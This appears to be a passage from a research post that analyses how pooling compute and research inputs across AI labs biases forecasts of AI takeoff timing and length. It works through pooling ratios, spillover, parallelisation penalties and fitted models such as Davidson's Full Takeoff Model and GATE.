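The delay depends about as much on the growth rate as on s. If the leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean forecast, a ratio of 3.5 means a delay of 12 months. If it grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of compute did recently, the delay is 16 months.

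These growth rates are for whole fleets, but the largest training run has apparently not grown since Grok 4 in July 2025. A lab whose runs stay the same size never catches up in FLOP, but it can catch up in effective compute by improving its algorithms. At the 3.5-fold yearly efficiency gain measured for 2022 to 2025, it would close a 3.5-fold gap in a year. If its runs also grew fourfold a year, its effective compute would grow 14-fold a year and the delay would shrink to less than six months. Overstating compute by 3.5 times therefore corresponds to a delay of between 6 and 16 months, depending on which kind of growth continues.

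### Dates and the length of takeoff

A ratio of 3.5 is 0.55 OOMs, or 14% of the four-OOM gap in Davidson's best guess. If the ratio stays the same, pooling doesn't make takeoff look 14% shorter, because the leader starts and finishes crossing the gap later than pooled compute would suggest, but still has to cross four OOMs.

With continuously compounded growth rates:

growth of the leader's compute = growth of pooled compute − growth of R

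If R is constant, the last term is zero and the leader's compute grows at the same rate as the pool. With steady fourfold growth, takeoff both starts and ends 11 months later than in the pooled forecast.

The delays to the start and end of takeoff differ if growth speeds up or slows down during takeoff. In Davidson's simplest estimate, which leaves out help from AI, the largest run gains 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 later. A shortfall of 0.55 OOMs then delays the start by 9 months and the end by 16, so takeoff lasts 7 months longer than the roughly eight years in the pooled forecast.

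Automation of AI research, however, shortens the delay that a given compute shortfall causes. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time in Davidson's simulations is 2.4 years for software efficiency and 2.7 years for computing power per dollar. One year before, the doubling times are 0.2 and 0.3 years. If spending stays constant, making up a 3.5-fold shortfall takes about 28 months at the earlier rates and less than three months at the later ones.

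However, takeoff would not shrink by nearly as much as the difference. Progress speeds up because AI does more of the research, and a lab with smaller training runs waits longer for that AI. If growth depended only on the size of the leader's run, every milestone would come later by the same number of months, and the length of takeoff would not change.

Davidson's simulations allow a rough check, because a run 3.5 times smaller has the same effect as a training requirement 3.5 times larger. Davidson ran them with median requirements of about 10^36 and 10^31 FLOP for human-level AI. The lower requirement brought the median date of full automation forward by 9.6 years, from 2043 to 2033, and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. If those effects are spread evenly over the five OOMs, a factor of 3.5 (0.55 OOMs) moves the date by about 13 months and changes the length of takeoff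 by less than two months. Part of the change in length comes from a narrower gap between the two kinds of AI, so pooling alone may affect the length even less.

Overstating the run 3.5 times also overstates the share of tasks that AI can do in a given year, by about 8 percentage points under *GATE*'s default settings. With those settings, the share rises from 10% to 100% over about 5.9 OOMs, and a factor of 3.5 is about 0.55 OOMs (0.55 ÷ 5.9 × 90 ≈ 8).

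### When the ratio changes

A changing ratio affects the speed of takeoff, and the ratio for final training runs has changed a great deal. The pool here consists of one near-frontier run from each developer.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| One run per developer (FLOP) | 8.2 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
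| Pooling ratio | 1.6 | 7.9 | 1.5 |

In 2024 the pool grew 3.7-fold, but the largest run was smaller than 2023's. In 2025 the pool grew 2.5-fold and the largest run grew 13-fold. A forecaster who tracked only the pool would have missed both the fall and the jump in the largest run. Over the two years, however, the pool grew ninefold and the largest run tenfold. Changes in the ratio of the pool to the largest run can account for most of the change in the largest run in a single year, yet almost cancel out over a longer period. The 2025 pool leaves out several models without compute estimates, so the ratio for that year is probably closer to 2.

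The ratio for the labs' fleets was steadier, at 3.5 at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Dean expected the ratio of world compute to the leader's to fall from between 10 and 20 in early 2025 to between 5 and 7 at the end of 2027. In that forecast, world compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share of it grows 1.5-fold, so the leader's compute grows 3.4-fold. A model that gave the leader a fixed share of world compute would have the leader's fleet growing by 0.35 OOMs a year instead of 0.53. Pooling all world compute fixes that share at 100%, so under this forecast it would overstate the leader's compute and understate its growth.

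Only a small part of that extra growth, about 9% a year, comes from the leader's rising share of the five labs' compute. On present evidence, rivalry among the top labs mainly changes when AI milestones arrive.

If the five labs merged and pooled their chips, the ratio would suddenly fall from 3.5 to 1, and the largest possible run would grow by 0.55 OOMs. In the middle of takeoff, that jump would cover 14% of a four-OOM gap and save up to 11 months at fourfold annual growth. If the gap were only one OOM, which Davidson considers possible, the jump would cover more than half of it. A merger before takeoff would make takeoff start and end earlier but leave its length about the same.

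Secrecy has the opposite effect. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.1 during takeoff because labs stopped publishing and guarded their methods better, effective frontier compute would be 1.8 times lower than if s had stayed at 0.5, even if no lab lost any chips. At fourfold growth, that would lengthen takeoff by about five months.

### Research speed

Pooling affects research less than it affects the size of training runs. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* both use a semi-endogenous growth model to convert research inputs into better software, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. In such a model, progress gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, so steady progress requires ever more research.

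Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of discovery, because people who work at the same time get in one another's way or try the same things. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The models represent it with a parallelisation penalty: they raise the research input to a power, λ, that is normally below 1. If λ is 0.5, twice as much research gives 1.4 times as much progress. Overstating the research input by a factor of R therefore overstates the speed of research by:

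R^λ

*GATE* starts with an estimate of about 0.4 for λ among people who work on Stockfish, a chess program. It multiplies this by 0.35 to get 0.14 for spending, because doubling spending does not double useful labour. Davidson's model uses 0.7 by default. The table shows how much pooling would overstate research speed in a model not fitted to past progress.

| λ | Five labs, s = 0 | Five labs, s = 0.5 | World, s = 0 |
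|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

A harsher penalty makes the error smaller, because if five times as many researchers would barely speed up a single lab, the leader loses little when most of them work for its rivals.

The error in speed starts at R^λ and then shrinks, because the excess research in the model uses up the easy discoveries too soon. Suppose that λ is 0.4, that φ, which determines how quickly discoveries get harder, has GATE's value of 0.32, and that software efficiency should be growing at a steady 70% a year. With 3.5 times too much research, growth starts out 65% too fast, but three years later it is only about 25% too fast. In the long run, the growth rate is right, but the level of software efficiency is 3.5^(0.4 ÷ 0.32), or 4.8, times too high. The median takeoff in Davidson's simulations lasts about three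 years, so a takeoff forecast would include much of the temporary error.

The distinction between speed and acceleration also matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and the resulting better software does the research faster still. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* explains that progress accelerates only if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. In the notation used here, r is λ ÷ φ, which does not include the pooling ratio R, so a constant R changes how fast such an explosion begins but not whether it happens.

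A lower λ could prevent it. With λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, r is 1.25, and it drops below 1 if λ falls by more than a fifth. That could happen if large numbers of AI researchers with the same training duplicated one another's work more than human researchers do. The evidence on r is too weak to show how far λ would have to fall. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates r at 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data, and calls even that evidence weak. Its 90% intervals are 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a branch of optimisation. Only the interval for programs that solve logic problems, 1.3 to 6.9, lies entirely above 1.

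### Duplication that past data already include

A defender of pooling could object that these corrections count duplication twice. A model fitted to past progress already includes the duplication of that period, and the parallelisation penalty also allows for wasted effort.

*GATE* shows how the fitting works. It assumes that software efficiency grew at 70% a year while the whole field spent about $5 billion a year on research, or 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. With starting efficiency set to 1, the constant that links spending to progress is:

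constant = 0.70 ÷ (5 × 10^9)^0.14 = 0.031

If only 1/3.5 of that spending, or $1.4 billion, was useful to the leader, the same calculation gives a constant of 0.037, and the model still produces 70%. Discounting the spending but keeping the old constant would give 59% for a year in which the measured figure was 70%. With λ at 0.4 or 0.7, it would give 42% or 29%. The objection is therefore right that a fitted model needs no discount for redundant spending if the redundant share stays the same.

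Constant duplication has no effect in Davidson's model, which depends only on the growth of cumulative research. The penalty does not change this, because the model applies it to each year's research before adding up the years.

The objection also shows that if a model does need a discount, the discount should apply to the research input, before the penalty. With λ = 0.4, dividing the research input by 3.5 to correct for rivalry slows modeled progress by a factor of 1.7. Dividing the rate of progress by 3.5 would ignore that the leader's first researchers achieve more than those it adds later.

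But fitting corrects only for duplication during the period the data cover. If spillover was 0.5 in that period and falls to 0.1, the useful research input drops by a factor of 1.8 relative to the total. A model that keeps the old constant then overstates research speed by 27% at λ = 0.4 and by 51% at λ = 0.7. Some decline in spillover is likely, because labs publish less about their methods than they used to. Spillover could also rise, for instance if AI systems become very good at working out a rival's methods from its products, and the fitted model would then understate research speed.

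The penalty accounts for rivalry less well than it seems to. Stockfish is an open-source project whose contributors work on the same program and can see one another's changes. An estimate from their work can measure how much people get in each other's way when they share everything, but it is little evidence about companies that hide their results. In a fitted model, the constant accounts for most of the effect of secrecy between companies, and it is right only while the amount of secrecy stays the same.

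It is also unclear whether a penalty estimated from human researchers applies to AI researchers, which might share each result instantly and waste less effort. With the best-guess settings in the online version of Davidson's model, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 (a stronger penalty) delays full automation from 2040 to 2045.

Finally, fitting the research equation does not correct the size of the training run. *GATE* starts from a single lab's actual run, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its planner can then use 10^28 FLOP a year, a tenth of a rough estimate for the whole world, because not every chip could be used for AI. By coincidence, this is about what OpenAI's average fleet in 2025 could do in a year at 40% utilisation, so rivalry adds almost nothing to the error at the start. But if the planner gives 90% of the compute to training, the run gains 9 × 10^27 FLOP in the first year,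 18 times the size of Grok 4's run. OpenAI's final runs probably took about 5% of its compute, an eighteenth of that share.

The Full Takeoff Model avoids this problem at first, because it sets the largest run's starting share of world compute from real runs. The problem returns as that share rises towards its 10% cap. A year-long run at the cap would need 1.8 times as many chips as OpenAI had for R&D at the end of 2025. At fourfold annual growth, closing that gap would take about five months.

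### The error for each kind of forecast

The table compares different kinds of forecast with effective frontier compute at the end of 2025. A figure below 1 means the forecast is too low.

| Kind of forecast | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the leader alone | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Compute of the five labs, pooled | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Compute of the whole world, pooled | 9.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
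| Research speed from the five labs' inputs, not fitted, λ = 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| The same, λ = 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Research speed from world inputs, not fitted, λ = 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Research speed, fitted to past data, constant duplication | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the s = 0 column applies to the size of a training run. The *AI 2027* compute forecast belongs in the top row, so it is about right in principle for training but could be too low for research. *GATE* pools the world's training compute, though its low starting figure happens to offset most of the error at first. For research, both *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model belong in the bottom row as long as labs duplicate one another's work about as much as they used to.

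For dates, the most important inputs are s and the growth rate of the leader's compute. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 shortens the delay by seven months, and varying the growth rate within its plausible range changes it by up to ten. Better chip counts would help much less, since raising R across its whole range, from 2.8 to 4.0, only lengthens the delay from 9 months to 12. For the length of takeoff, the important inputs are how much R, s and λ change along the way, and there is hardly any data on s or λ.

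Other inputs to the same models are far more uncertain than the pooling ratio. Davidson ranks the compute needed to train human-level AI as the most important parameter for takeoff speed, followed by the size of the effective FLOP gap and the parallelisation penalty. In *GATE*, the training requirement can vary by eight OOMs, compared with 0.55 OOMs (about 3.5x) for rivalry among the five labs. How the leader allocates its own chips can also matter more than rivalry. If OpenAI put half of its R&D compute into one final run, instead of a tenth into all its final runs combined, its largest run would grow at least fivefold.
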